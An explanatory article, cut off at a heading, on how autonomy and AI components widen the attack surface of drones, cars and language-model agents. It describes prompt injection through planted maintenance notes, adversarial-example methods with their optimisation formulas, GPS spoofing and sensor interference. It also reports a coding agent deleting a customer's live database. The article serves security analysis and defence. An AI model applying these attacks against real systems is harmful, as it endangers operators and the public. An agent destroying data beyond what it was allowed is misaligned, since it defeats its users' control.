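# How autonomy and AI components enlarge the attack surface of automated decision systems

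## What an attack surface is and what autonomy adds to a system

An automated decision system makes or carries out decisions without a person making each one. Some are only software, such as programs that trade shares or screen loan applications. Others, such as self-driving cars and drones, move about in the physical world. Like any computer system, each has an attack surface, which is the set of points through which an attacker can send data into the system, take data out of it or influence what it does. These points include login pages, radio receivers and the channels through which manufacturers send software updates.

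Many automated decision systems now contain AI components, whose behaviour comes from a learned model or from automated reasoning and search. Many also have some autonomy, the ability to choose their next action in situations their designers did not specify in advance. Both add new routes to the attack surface and change how much harm an attacker can do through the old ones. The distinction matters in practice because competent security teams know how to respond to an old problem such as a stolen password, while a newer one, such as an image model that misreads a sign someone has marked, has no complete remedy.

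### Exposure, vulnerability and risk

The programmer Michael Howard introduced the phrase "attack surface" to software security in a 2003 magazine article, and people have used it loosely ever since. In *Attack Surface Definitions*, Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018) reviewed 644 works that contain the phrase and found that 459 (71%) neither defined it nor cited a definition. The definitions they found fell into six groups, which describe different things. In one group, the attack surface is the flaws that users can reach, so a system without flaws has no attack surface, while in another it is the defences.

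The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *attack surface* more usefully as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. A point therefore belongs to the attack surface even if the attempt would fail.

Sheh, Geappen and Harriss, in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, explain an attack surface using the example of a locked room. The room's attack surface includes the doors and windows, but also the walls, floor, ceiling and ducts, and a good lock on the door doesn't stop someone from crawling in through a duct. The room also illustrates the difference between exposure, vulnerability and risk, which people often confuse. The duct is an exposure, meaning that a route exists. If the grille over the duct comes off by hand, that is a vulnerability, which NIST's *vulnerability*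 entry defines as a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger. Risk depends on how likely anyone is to try the duct and what they would find inside, so an empty room with a loose grille is exposed and vulnerable but at almost no risk. NIST's *risk* entry likewise treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact.

Authors use these terms differently. NIST's *Exposure* entry defines the word more broadly, as the extent to which an organisation is subject to a risk. The narrower sense, in which exposure means only that a route exists, has a large advantage because an engineer can establish an exposure from a system's design before anybody has found a flaw. This matters a lot for learned models because, as Sheh and colleagues point out, nobody can comprehensively verify what a deep-learning system has learned. An engineer may know that camera images reach the model long before knowing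 which images the model will get wrong.

### Automation, autonomy and a drone in two versions

An automated system follows set rules, like a robot that works through its instructions and stops when it meets an obstacle. An autonomous system makes decisions from its own sensing and computation. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, distinguishes the two by the autonomous system's ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. According to the guide, people want autonomous systems for this ability, but it also makes it hard to be confident in them.

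Autonomy in real machines is a matter of degree. One drone flies straight to a given point, another steers around unexpected obstacles, and a third compares several paths by power use and danger before picking one. Even a drone under manual control usually has a little autonomy. Sheh and colleagues describe modest models that use satellite positioning and cameras to hold steady against the wind, so that the pilot can fly as if the air were still. This makes flying easier, but the pilot may stop noticing how hard the drone is working to hold steady. A pilot who orders slow flight into a strong headwind may not realise that the drone is already near its mechanical limit, and may then order a manoeuvre that it cannot perform.

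Suppose a power company sends a drone along its lines to look for damage and can choose between two versions of the drone.

A person on the ground flies the piloted drone by radio, sending movement commands from a controller and watching the video that comes back. Later, an engineer reviews the photographs, decides which parts need attention and types the repair orders into the company's work system.

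The self-routing drone waits in a weatherproof box on a substation roof, takes off on a schedule and chooses its own route. A learned image model judges whether each insulator (the part that holds a live wire away from the pylon) is damaged. The findings go to a language-model agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps by observing, choosing actions and using tools. The agent reads them together with old maintenance notes and files repair orders without a person approving each one. The design is realistic; Sheh and colleagues describe emergency-service drones that launch themselves from rooftop pods and connect to dispatch systems.

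The second version needs far more connections than the first because the machine itself must now fetch or send the weather data, maps and orders that a person used to handle. Each connection adds entry points, which are parts of the system that receive data from outside, directly or through another part. Some attackers may only want the company's network, and the drone may be the least protected device with access to it.

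### The loop, and what has to go right in it

An autonomous system works in a loop of sensing, interpreting, planning, and acting. Data enters at every step, as in the example of the self-routing drone.

| Step | What happens | Data that enters |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras photograph the line; receivers pick up satellite positioning signals and position broadcasts from nearby aircraft | Light and radio signals, including anything a stranger has placed in view or transmitted |
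| Interpreting | Software estimates where the drone is; the image model labels each insulator | Sensor readings, and the labelled photographs from which the model learned months earlier |
| Planning | The planner picks the next stretch of line; the agent decides which repairs to order | Maps, weather reports, battery level, company instructions, old maintenance notes |
| Acting | The motors turn; the agent files an order | Commands on their way to the motors, updates to the motor software, replies from the work system |

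The company controls little of this data. It does not run the positioning satellites, and it cannot stop a passer-by from painting a pylon. The training photographs entered the system long before the first flight, so an attacker could have tampered with them without going near the drone. Errors also pass from one step of the loop to the next. A false position at the sensing step produces a wrong route at the planning step, which determines what the cameras photograph next.

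*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of workshops on trustworthy autonomous systems, traces some of these systems' vulnerabilities to the conventional software they run on. Programmers have built up this software, which consists of operating systems, run-time systems and libraries, over many years, and it contains security flaws. The report argues that four requirements of autonomous systems bring new sources of vulnerability.

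The system must perceive the world accurately, which usually requires unmodified signals from several sensors. It combines these signals into a model of its surroundings, so an attacker who alters a signal can alter the model without breaking into any computer.

The system's commands must also reach its motors and other moving parts unmodified. Good perception and planning do not protect against an attacker who can change those commands on the way.

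The third requirement is that the whole cycle of sensing, interpreting and acting must finish before the decision is out of date. Dstl gives the example of a vehicle that decides to change direction three seconds after it has hit a tree. An attacker can therefore do damage just by slowing the cycle down.

Finally, the system has limited sensing, processing, communication and power, and its defences use some of each, leaving less for its work. On a drone, for example, checking the authenticity of every message takes computation, which drains the battery and shortens flying time.

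At least two of these requirements also apply to systems that aren't autonomous, although Topcu and colleagues call them unique to autonomous systems. The piloted drone and an ordinary car both need commands to arrive intact and on time, and the same workshop report mentions a 2010 attack, Car Shark, that took control of a car. Autonomy often removes the person who would notice a problem. A pilot whose drone responds late or veers to the left can see this and correct for it. *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, by Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues, gives a central place to the absence of a human operator who could compensate for a malfunction in real time. The four requirements are therefore more useful for identifying where trouble can start than for judging how much of it is new.

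### Inherited, amplified and added exposure

Hardly anyone disputes that autonomous systems have both old weaknesses and new ones. Topcu and colleagues think so, as does Dstl, and Atkinson argued in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines* that autonomy produces kinds of fault that other automation does not have. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in authentication (the checking of identities) or memory handling, from risks that come from the embedded models. The second group covers attacks on a model during training or use, planted backdoors, and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with. The last of these needs no attacker, so it concerns the attack surface only where somebody can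 provoke the behaviour on purpose.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents present novel threats, and equally wide agreement that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. This agreement leaves open how much of the danger is new. Dividing threats into old and new also leaves no place for an old route of attack that has become more dangerous, so three classes work better than two.

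An inherited exposure is an attack route that would exist, with the same effect, if fixed code or a person replaced the AI component. An added exposure is an attack route that would disappear with that replacement. An amplified exposure is a conventional attack route that has a greater effect, reaches further or goes undetected for longer because the system is autonomous.

An attack can reach further because a whole fleet may run the same software, so an attack that succeeds on one machine works on all of them. It can also go undetected for longer because people get used to odd behaviour. Sheh and colleagues observe that when a system often acts in ways its users cannot explain, and changes as it learns, malicious activity is harder to tell from ordinary activity. An insider can also deflect questions by blaming the AI, sometimes when the system contains no AI.

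The definitions classify an exposure by how the attack would turn out after the replacement. If the attack would fail, the exposure is added. If it would do just as much harm as it does to the autonomous system, the exposure is inherited. If it would still work but do less harm, the exposure is amplified.

A stolen password has no class on its own, because the rule classifies a route together with its effect. If a thief uses an engineer's password to log into the power company's work system and file a false repair order, a crew drives out to a healthy pylon. This would happen whether an agent or a human files the genuine orders, so the exposure is inherited. If the password instead opens the account that schedules flights, the thief can file a false flight plan. With the piloted drone, a pilot sees the plan and may well ask why the company wants pictures of a military base. The self-routing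 drones take off without that check, so this exposure is amplified.

A forged satellite signal gives the drone's receiver a false position. Sheh and colleagues describe how the drone can then attach the wrong location to its data, which passes the error into the organisation's records. This can happen to either the piloted or the self-routing drone, but a pilot can see from the video that the river is on the wrong side. Unless its builders have given it some similar check, the self-routing drone plans its next leg from the false position, and its agent may order work on a pylon that needs none. The attack route exists with or without a pilot, but the harm is greater without one, so the exposure is amplified.

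Researchers have shown that a few small stickers on a road sign can make a learned model mistake it for a different sign, while a human observer would not think its meaning had changed. The attack would fail if a person replaced the model, so the exposure is added rather than inherited. The altered sign is an adversarial example, an input changed so that a learned model misreads it. Sheh and colleagues compare such inputs to optical illusions, and they are right that people can be fooled too. A convincing counterfeit sign will deceive drivers as well as models, so that exposure is inherited. The stickers, however, exploit an illusion that people do not share. The agent that files repair orders also has an added exposure, prompt injection, in which text planted in a maintenance note acts as an instruction to the language model.

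The rule's answer can depend on what replaces the software. In 2020 an artist slowly pulled a wagon of 99 phones across a bridge, and Google Maps reported a traffic jam. The exposure looks added if the replacement is a traffic officer at the bridge, because the trick would fail, but it looks inherited if the replacement is a few lines of fixed code that count slow-moving phones, because the trick would still work. So one has to choose the replacement before applying the rule, and the sensible choice is whatever would otherwise do the job. Here that is the fixed code, since no one would station an officer at every bridge, so the exposure counts as inherited.

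The same choice of comparison matters for the forged satellite signal. A drone that follows a fixed list of map positions would go astray just as the self-routing one does, so compared with that drone, the only added harm is the needless repair order. The power company's realistic alternative is the piloted drone, with a pilot watching the video and an engineer reviewing the photographs.

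## Conventional weaknesses, and how autonomy makes them worse

Both versions of the power company's drone run on ordinary computers. An attacker who controls the computer can change the image model's answer from "damaged" to "intact" on its way to the next program, without having to fool the model. Most of the parts that allow this would be there even without the AI.

### The stack beneath the model

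The bottom layer is the operating system, often a version of Linux, which allocates memory, files and processor time. An attacker who gains full control of it also controls every program above it, including the planner and any software meant to detect attacks.

On many robots the next layer is middleware, which carries messages between programs. It lets a camera program send pictures to a planner and the planner send commands to the motors. The best-known example is the Robot Operating System (ROS), which despite its name runs on top of an ordinary operating system. The first version of ROS did not check who had sent a message, so any computer that could reach a robot's network could read its sensors or move it. In 2018 Nicholas DeMarinis and colleagues at Brown University reported that they had scanned the internet and found more than 100 ROS systems open to anyone. With permission, they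 read camera pictures from a robot at another university and moved it. The successor, ROS 2, can authenticate and encrypt messages, but developers have to switch this on.

Libraries of ready-made code sit above the middleware. An image library turns a camera file into a picture, and a bug in it can let an attacker use a malformed file to take over the program before any model processes the picture. Machine-learning libraries have ordinary bugs too. The cloud-security company Orca found at least one known vulnerability at 81.2% of companies running AI packages, according to Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* (2026).

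A trained model usually arrives as a file that appears to contain only numbers, but some formats can also hold instructions that the computer runs while it rebuilds the stored objects, a step called deserialisation. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, describe such a flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for language models. Before the model produced any output, a crafted model file could run any code the attacker chose. (Tampering with the numbers to change what the model does is a different attack.) *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of 753 posts by developers on two code-sharing sites, found that unsafe deserialisation was among the problems they raised most often. Conventional software carries the same risk, since a program from an outside source can also be malicious. But an engineer who would refuse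 to run an unknown program may still open an unknown model, because the file looks like data.

Finally, the drone depends on accounts and cloud services, such as storage for the photographs, the service that runs the language model, and the keys that let the agent file repair orders. Help Net Security reports from the Orca data that many agents run with default permissions and no separation from a company's live systems. A stolen key may then give an attacker access to far more than the agent needs.

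### Two experiments on ordinary cars

Inside a car or drone, small computers control the motors, brakes and sensors and exchange messages over a shared cable, the bus. In 2010 Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego tested what an attacker with access to the bus could do. They plugged a laptop into the diagnostic socket under the dashboard of two ordinary cars of the same 2009 model, then read and sent messages with their own program, CarShark. Messages on the bus carried no proof of who had sent them, so the laptop could impersonate any computer in the car. The team stopped the engine, disabled the brakes and braked individual wheels, and repeated some of these attacks with the car moving on a closed runway.

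In 2011, Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, from the same two universities, showed that an attacker could take over a car's computers without getting into the car. This answered the obvious objection that someone who can get into the car with a laptop could just as well cut the brake lines. They broke in through a doctored music disc, a mechanic's diagnostic device, Bluetooth and the car's built-in mobile phone connection. Each route gave them control of all the car's computers, and an attacker using the phone connection could be anywhere.

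Neither experiment involved an AI component, so a self-driving car with the same kind of bus is open to all the same attacks. A human driver can compensate for an attack only through a control that the attacker has not reached, and in the 2010 tests pressing the brake pedal did not stop the car. Removing the driver would therefore make that particular attack little worse.

### False satellite signals

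A positioning receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and most civilian ones carry no proof of origin. An attacker can transmit imitations that the receiver locks onto, and then shift them so that the calculated position drifts. This attack, called spoofing, is often worse than jamming, which drowns out the signals, because a jammed receiver at least indicates that it has lost its position.

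In 2012 Todd Humphreys and his group at the University of Texas at Austin sent false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone at White Sands in New Mexico from more than half a kilometre away. The drone was hovering on autopilot. The false signals made it seem to be climbing, so the autopilot descended, and a safety pilot had to take over to keep it from hitting the ground.

The autopilot followed fixed rules, so the attack did not depend on an AI component. A person saved the drone, but the power company's self-routing version has no one in that role. Its builders can replace some of that protection by programming the drone to compare its satellite position with accelerometer readings, camera images and a map, and not to act when they disagree. Europe's Galileo satellites now also authenticate their civilian messages, although an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them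 after a delay.

### An agent program with 470 security advisories

OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's files, web browser, messaging apps and command line, so that the model can act on the person's computer. It first appeared in November 2025 under another name. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 security advisories filed against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the program at fault.

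The gateway, which checks logins and passes messages between the other parts, accounted for 121 advisories, and the connections to messaging apps for 119. The messaging flaws repeatedly arose because the program identified trusted senders by details that a sender could change. Another 77 advisories concerned the filter that controls which commands the agent may run. The filter checked a command by its wording, but the same command can be worded in many ways. Only 11 concerned the context window, all the text the model reads during a session, where prompt injection takes effect.

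Suwansathit and colleagues found three flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together let a request by the language model run any code on the user's computer, with no login. An attacker could therefore begin by steering the model and then exploit ordinary software flaws. The separate ratings did not show how the flaws could be combined. Attacks can also run in the opposite order. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) gives the example of a conventional code-injection flaw that lets an attacker alter a model's inputs, making prompt injection possible.

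### UNIDIR's division

Several years before such agents existed, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, Vignard's 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), considered how autonomy would change the security of weapons. It separated weaknesses that conventional weapons already have, and that autonomy makes worse, from those that are unique to autonomous weapons or particularly acute in them. After a review in 2014, the US Defense Department's head of operational testing had already concluded that nearly all the weapon systems tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack.

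The table sets Vignard's division beside the three classes of exposure.

| Weakness | Vignard's division | Class of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One software flaw in every weapon of a type | Exacerbated | Amplified |
| Jamming and electromagnetic pulses | Exacerbated | Inherited, though autonomy can remove some of the harm from jamming |
| Flawed or sabotaged commercial parts | Exacerbated | Inherited, or amplified if nobody is there to notice |
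| No contact with operators, who cannot tell whether an attacker has got in | Unique or acute | Amplified |
| Long deployment, with time for an attacker to look for flaws | Unique or acute | Amplified |
| Decisions that operators cannot explain or did not expect | Unique or acute | Amplified, because they make an attack harder to spot |
| Inputs altered to mislead a learned model, and sabotaged training data | Unique or acute | Added |

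Most of the weaknesses Vignard lists as "unique or acute" are conventional ones that autonomy makes worse. The heading covers both weaknesses that are acute in autonomous weapons and those that are unique to them, but these are different problems. A navy worried about long deployments can shorten them or arrange regular contact, but neither measure helps with an image model that misreads an altered picture.

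### How an old flaw comes to do more harm

When many machines run copies of the same software, they can share the same flaws. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying AI agents, cites reports of about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet, of which more than 15,000 were open to takeover by known methods. Conventional software is also widely copied, but the harm grows when each copy can act on its own.

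In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree. It gave an attacker within radio range full control, and a compromised robot could go on to take over others nearby. A fleet that ran several different programs would not fall to one flaw in this way, but Vignard points out that variety makes it harder to get machines to work together. (Copies of one learned model can also make the same mistakes, which is a separate problem from sharing a bug.)

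An attacker has more time when the operator is further from the system. Vignard expects flaws in autonomous weapons to go unnoticed for longer because their operators are more distant in space and time and less involved with them. At the power company, an engineer may see Monday's repair orders without having watched Saturday night's flight.

Long unattended deployment adds to the risk. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts internet traffic, was in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it. Vignard quotes an estimate that such flaws last ten months on average before someone finds and fixes them. A drone left in a box on a substation roof for ten months gives an attacker many chances to break in through its radio, or to climb up and open the box.

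Even a known flaw can be hard to fix. A machine in the field may be out of contact when the update is ready, and Vignard asks whether the operator could then patch it remotely, recall it or at least shut it down safely. An engineer who changes a library that a learned model uses has to retest the whole system, because a small difference in how the library prepares images can change the model's output.

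The security company Orca found that 99.9% of alerts about AI vulnerabilities with an available fix remained unpatched, but it gave no comparison with other software. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) reports that customers of the testing company Cobalt resolved 38.4% of the findings from its tests of AI and language-model systems, the lowest rate for any type of system. The reasons given were that few staff understand both security and AI, that many AI projects are new, and that the fix often has to come from the model's vendor. Both companies sell security services and so benefit from alarming numbers, but the dependence on vendors is plausible because a company can't retrain somebody else's model.

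Nobody has the data to measure how much autonomy amplifies conventional weaknesses, so the case for amplification rests on the mechanisms and on single incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events. Among those in which a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 8% of cases with simple assistants and 54% of cases with fully autonomous systems, but the two groups contain different kinds of report. Of the 83 assistant cases, 76 were demonstrations or flaws that researchers had disclosed, which hardly ever involve harm, while 33 of the 59 fully autonomous cases were real attacks or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full catalogue the same mix of reports, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

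### What autonomy takes away

Some attacks that work on the piloted drone fail on the self-routing one. The piloted drone needs an unbroken radio link, so an attacker can jam the link to end the inspection, or take over the link and fly the drone away. The self-routing drone can finish its work without the link, and Vignard notes that some people use this as an argument for making weapons more autonomous.

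The benefit depends on how little the drone relies on radio. An attacker can try to forge any orders it accepts in flight, but if it accepts none, the company can't call it back after learning that something is wrong. A reasonable compromise is to accept only a few authenticated commands, such as an order to return and land, though an attacker can still block those.

Attackers also target people. A caller posing as a manager can talk a pilot into flying to the wrong place, and a bribe can persuade an engineer to overlook a broken insulator. Neither method works on a route planner. Replacing the engineer with a language-model agent is less of an improvement, because the agent is open to prompt injection. This may leave the company worse off, since an engineer who has fallen for a trick once is likely to be warier the next time, while the same trick may work every day on an agent that has no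 record of the incident.

### The case that AI adds little

Some security specialists think talk of new dangers distracts from old ones. In *Trail of Bits's Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, a security firm's submission to the White House science office, Brown and Khlaaf argue that regulators should treat AI systems as an extension of other software because developers make them in the same way. They find no unique software component that would justify a general licensing scheme for AI. However, they are writing about regulation and accept that AI may cause novel harms in some fields, so their argument does not establish how attackers get into AI systems.

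Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues more plausibly that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. A language model on its own only produces text. It can delete a database or pay an invoice because somebody gave it an account with permission to do so, and accounts with too much permission were already dangerous when only scripts and junior staff had them. The remedies are also old and include narrow permissions, separate accounts for testing and live work, and good records of who did what.

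*92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) reports on IBM's 2026 study of data breaches at 602 companies, in which 92% of the companies that had an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls. Showing that poor controls cause these incidents would also require the figure for companies that had none. If 90% of those companies had inadequate controls too, the 92% would be very weak evidence. Attackers came in through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service at about one in five affected companies, which is a smaller figure but more direct evidence.

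### Counting flaws

Ma and colleagues come closest to counting conventional flaws, AI-specific flaws and combinations of the two, though they counted vulnerabilities rather than incidents. From three public databases, they collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. Five researchers then read the records to determine whether an attack had to involve a language model.

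In 2,772 cases, the flaw had nothing to do with language models. Another 75 were conventional flaws in language-model systems. In the other 41, or 1.4% of the total, the attack needed a language model. An earlier dataset that Ma and colleagues cite had 11 such cases out of 1,229.

The 41 are best understood as chains. In 27 of them, the model wrote program code or a database query that ordinary software then ran, so an attacker needed both influence over the model and a program that trusted its output. Just over half were rated critical. On this reading, the count is 2,847 conventional flaws, 41 chains and no purely AI-specific flaws.

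The zero is due more to what the databases record than to AI itself. They record faults that exist in particular versions of a program and can be corrected in a later one. The general tendency of language models to follow planted instructions isn't that kind of fault. Ma and colleagues also left doubtful cases out of the 41, so the 1.4% is probably somewhat low.

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) used keywords to select 295 security advisories on GitHub from January 2025 to January 2026. All the programming weaknesses they found belonged to familiar classes, such as code injection and unsafe deserialisation. They then took a random sample of 100 advisories for packages with a likely connection to language models and labelled them by the kind of risk to an AI application. Supply-chain problems appeared in 44%, excessive permission or autonomy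 in 20% and prompt injection in 18%, and 37% had more than one label.

These two results are compatible because a weakness label describes the mistake in the code, while the classes of exposure depend on whether the attack would still work without the AI component. For example, a calculator program might use a language model to turn a question into a formula and then run whatever the model writes. Ma and colleagues list a flaw of this kind in LangChain, a toolkit for building language-model applications. The mistake is code injection, which is decades old. The exposure still counts as added, because if fixed code wrote the formulas from a short list of permitted operations, the attacker would have nothing to influence.

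OpenClaw's gateway is harder to classify. Its flaws are ordinary login flaws, so they count as inherited if the gateway is compared with a remote-control program that has the same access. But a person who handles their own files and messages needs no gateway, so compared with that person, the entire gateway is extra attack surface. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), which sorted 521 weaknesses in OpenClaw, also places many of the reports on the boundary between conventional software security and failures specific to agents.

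### Counting incidents

Flaws recorded in a database may never hurt anyone, so incidents are better evidence of what attackers do. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 in which a language-model agent took a harmful action. They checked 253 reports against the most detailed sources available and kept 199.

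Of the 199 cases, 89 were researchers' demonstrations on products already on the market, and 76 of those were prompt injections. Real harm occurred in another 72, but only two of those were prompt injections. Eight involved an attacker who used some other route, and 62 involved no attacker.

The 62 accidents partly support Cosgrove. Typical causes were an action on the wrong target or a powerful action that nobody had to approve, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline and ran five current models on them. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% when the researchers removed the hazard blamed in the report, for example by taking the conventional precaution of giving the agent a temporary database to test on. Someone who can place such a hazard in an agent's way could cause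 similar harm on purpose.

The study can't show what share of attacks are conventional, because Wang and colleagues included only incidents that resulted from an action the agent chose and excluded those caused by the vendor's own infrastructure. An attack in which someone logged into a company's server with a stolen password and never touched the agent would not appear. Reviews of attack research have a similar limit. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) identified 284 distinct attacks in 98 sources, but they included only attacks on the workings of agents, so their total doesn't measure how often attackers use stolen passwords instead.

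Publicity further distorts the numbers. In the catalogue by Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, a single research website supplied 75 of the 336 cases in which a generative system acted, and none of the 75 involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts depend on who publishes and do not measure how often agents fail. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also finds relatively few documented attacks on systems in operation, despite an extensive academic literature. Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University's *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported a similar scarcity of real cases.

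Prompt injection is common in demonstrations but rare in recorded harm, for at least two possible reasons. Criminals may not bother with it while stolen passwords still work. Or they may be using it undetected, since a company may never learn that its agent forwarded a few emails, though it would notice the loss of its database at once. The incident records don't show which explanation is correct, but if the second is, the count of two is much too low.

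The evidence suggests that companies should fix passwords, permissions and updates first. But agents can also create new risks. The 76 demonstrated prompt injections worked on products that people were already using, and they would have failed if a hard-coded program had been doing the agent's job.

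## Attacks through sensors and perception models

A self-driving car has to photograph whatever is in front of it, and its perception model, the learned model that turns pictures into a list of objects, computes its output from those pictures. Anyone who can put something in view can therefore send data to the model without using a network connection, having an account or exploiting a bug, so strong passwords and prompt updates don't block this input.

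A barcode reader running fixed code and a perception model can both take in any image, but the barcode reader's programmers decided which patterns count as a barcode and can write the rule down. A perception model learns its patterns from examples, and nobody can list the images it will get wrong. An attacker can search for one of those images and then recreate it in the street.

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, collect many ways of doing this. In one experiment a round mirror threw sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the model read it as 80. Another used LEDs whose flicker people cannot see but which a camera records as stripes across the sign. Some reflective patches look harmless by day and mislead the model only when headlights strike them at night. Attackers can also disturb the camera itself. *AD$^2$* (2026) describes sound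 that upsets the motion sensors in an image stabiliser, which blurs the picture, and electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips to it. (A sign can also carry words that a language model obeys, but that is a form of prompt injection.)

### The search for a small change

An adversarial example is the solution to an optimisation problem. Let x be a picture, stored as a long list of pixel values, let y be its correct label, and let f be the model, so that f(x) = y when the model is right. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

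f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote the size of the change, for example the largest change to any one pixel's value, and ε is the limit on that size, often set low enough that a person would not notice the change. Sticker attacks instead allow any change to the pixels under the sticker and none to the rest.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can find a suitable δ without trying every possibility, by adapting the calculation used to train the model. Training uses a loss L, a number that is large when the model's answer is wrong, and calculates how to adjust each of the model's internal weights to reduce it. The attacker runs almost the same calculation on the pixels, but to increase the loss. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a method that does this in a single step, changing every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. A picture has many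 thousands of pixels, so the small changes add up. In their best-known example, a change too faint to see made a model label a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

A change calculated for one photograph rarely works in the street, where the angle, distance and light keep varying. The attacker therefore looks for one pattern that does well on average:

maximise over δ: E[ L( f( t(x + δ) ), y ) ], with t drawn from T.

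Here t is one random transformation, such as a rotation, a change in size or dimmer lighting, T is the range of transformations the attacker expects, and E is the average over them. Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced this method in 2017 and used it to print a plastic turtle that a model labelled as a rifle from most angles. The method's weakness is that a pattern can score well on average across all distances and still fail at the distance where the car decides whether to brake.

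Attackers often have no copy of the target model, but they can design the pattern on a public model instead. The pattern sometimes fools the target too, because models trained on similar images learn similar features. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), patches designed on one driving model worked about as well on a second model with a different decision-making part. But both models used the same type of network to process images, so this test was easier than attacking a car whose model is unknown.

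### From a painted van to the brakes

Suppose someone covers the back of a parked van with a printed pattern that makes camera-based perception models fail to detect the van, and a self-driving car approaches in the same lane.

The detector examines the frames one at a time, perhaps 20 a second. A pattern meant to hide a van from it has to work while the van grows from a few pixels to most of the picture, in whatever light there is that day. If the pattern fails at some distances, the detector will report the van in those frames.

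A tracker then links detections from one frame to the next. It typically starts a track after a few detections in a row and deletes the track only after a run of misses. If the detector found the van early on, scattered misses will not delete its track.

Next, the software may combine the camera's results with those of other sensors, a step called sensor fusion. The van's body reflects laser pulses whatever is printed on it, so fusion will often correct the camera's error, unless the software trusts the camera over the laser. A stop sign has less of this protection. A laser scanner detects it only as a flat plate on a pole, so the software may need a stored map to catch the error.

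The planner only reacts to objects that affect the car's route, so hiding a van in the next lane doesn't change how the car drives. If the van is in the car's own lane, the error still has to last long enough to cause a collision. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, so if the pattern hides the van at 100 metres but fails at 40, the car can still stop.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, drew on 121 papers to map such chains for attacks on cars, ground robots and drones. They found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against a system with sensor fusion. They also note that real driving software differs from the simple chains of models that researchers usually attack. For example, Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo, does not predict the movement of stationary objects, so an earlier attack that relied on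 a system predicting that a parked car would move would fail against it.

Later steps can also make an error worse. It is hard for an attacker to use laser pulses to create a ghost car right in front of the victim, but easier to create one farther away. If the ghost moves, the tracker assigns it a speed, the prediction step extends its path into the victim's lane, and the planner brakes hard. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated a related effect on recorded driving data by switching an object's label from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the original track, and the software no longer predicted where the car would go. The experiment shows that the error spreads through the software, but not that it causes a crash, because no vehicle reacted to it.

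Some newer driving systems replace these separate steps with one model that turns camera images directly into steering and speed. *AD$^2$* defines an attack on such a system as a series of altered frames that produces a series of control commands that disrupts safe driving. These systems have no separate tracker to compensate for a misreading, although a model that takes in several past frames may do something similar.

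### What 70% of frames means

Many papers report the share of frames in which an attack fools the detector. Suppose that share is 70% for the painted van, and the tracker deletes the van after ten misses in a row. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing the van in all ten frames of a given run would be 0.7^10, or about 3%.

Consecutive camera frames aren't independent. Two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show nearly the same van in nearly the same light, so a pattern that hides the van in one will probably hide it in the next. If the detector misses the van in 70% of frames overall, the chance of ten misses in a row is about 3% when frames are independent (0.7¹⁰), about 44% when a miss follows a miss 95% of the time (0.7 × 0.95⁹), and 70% when all ten frames succeed or fail together. The same per-frame miss rate can therefore describe an attack that rarely works or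 one that usually does.

### Stop signs in a simulator

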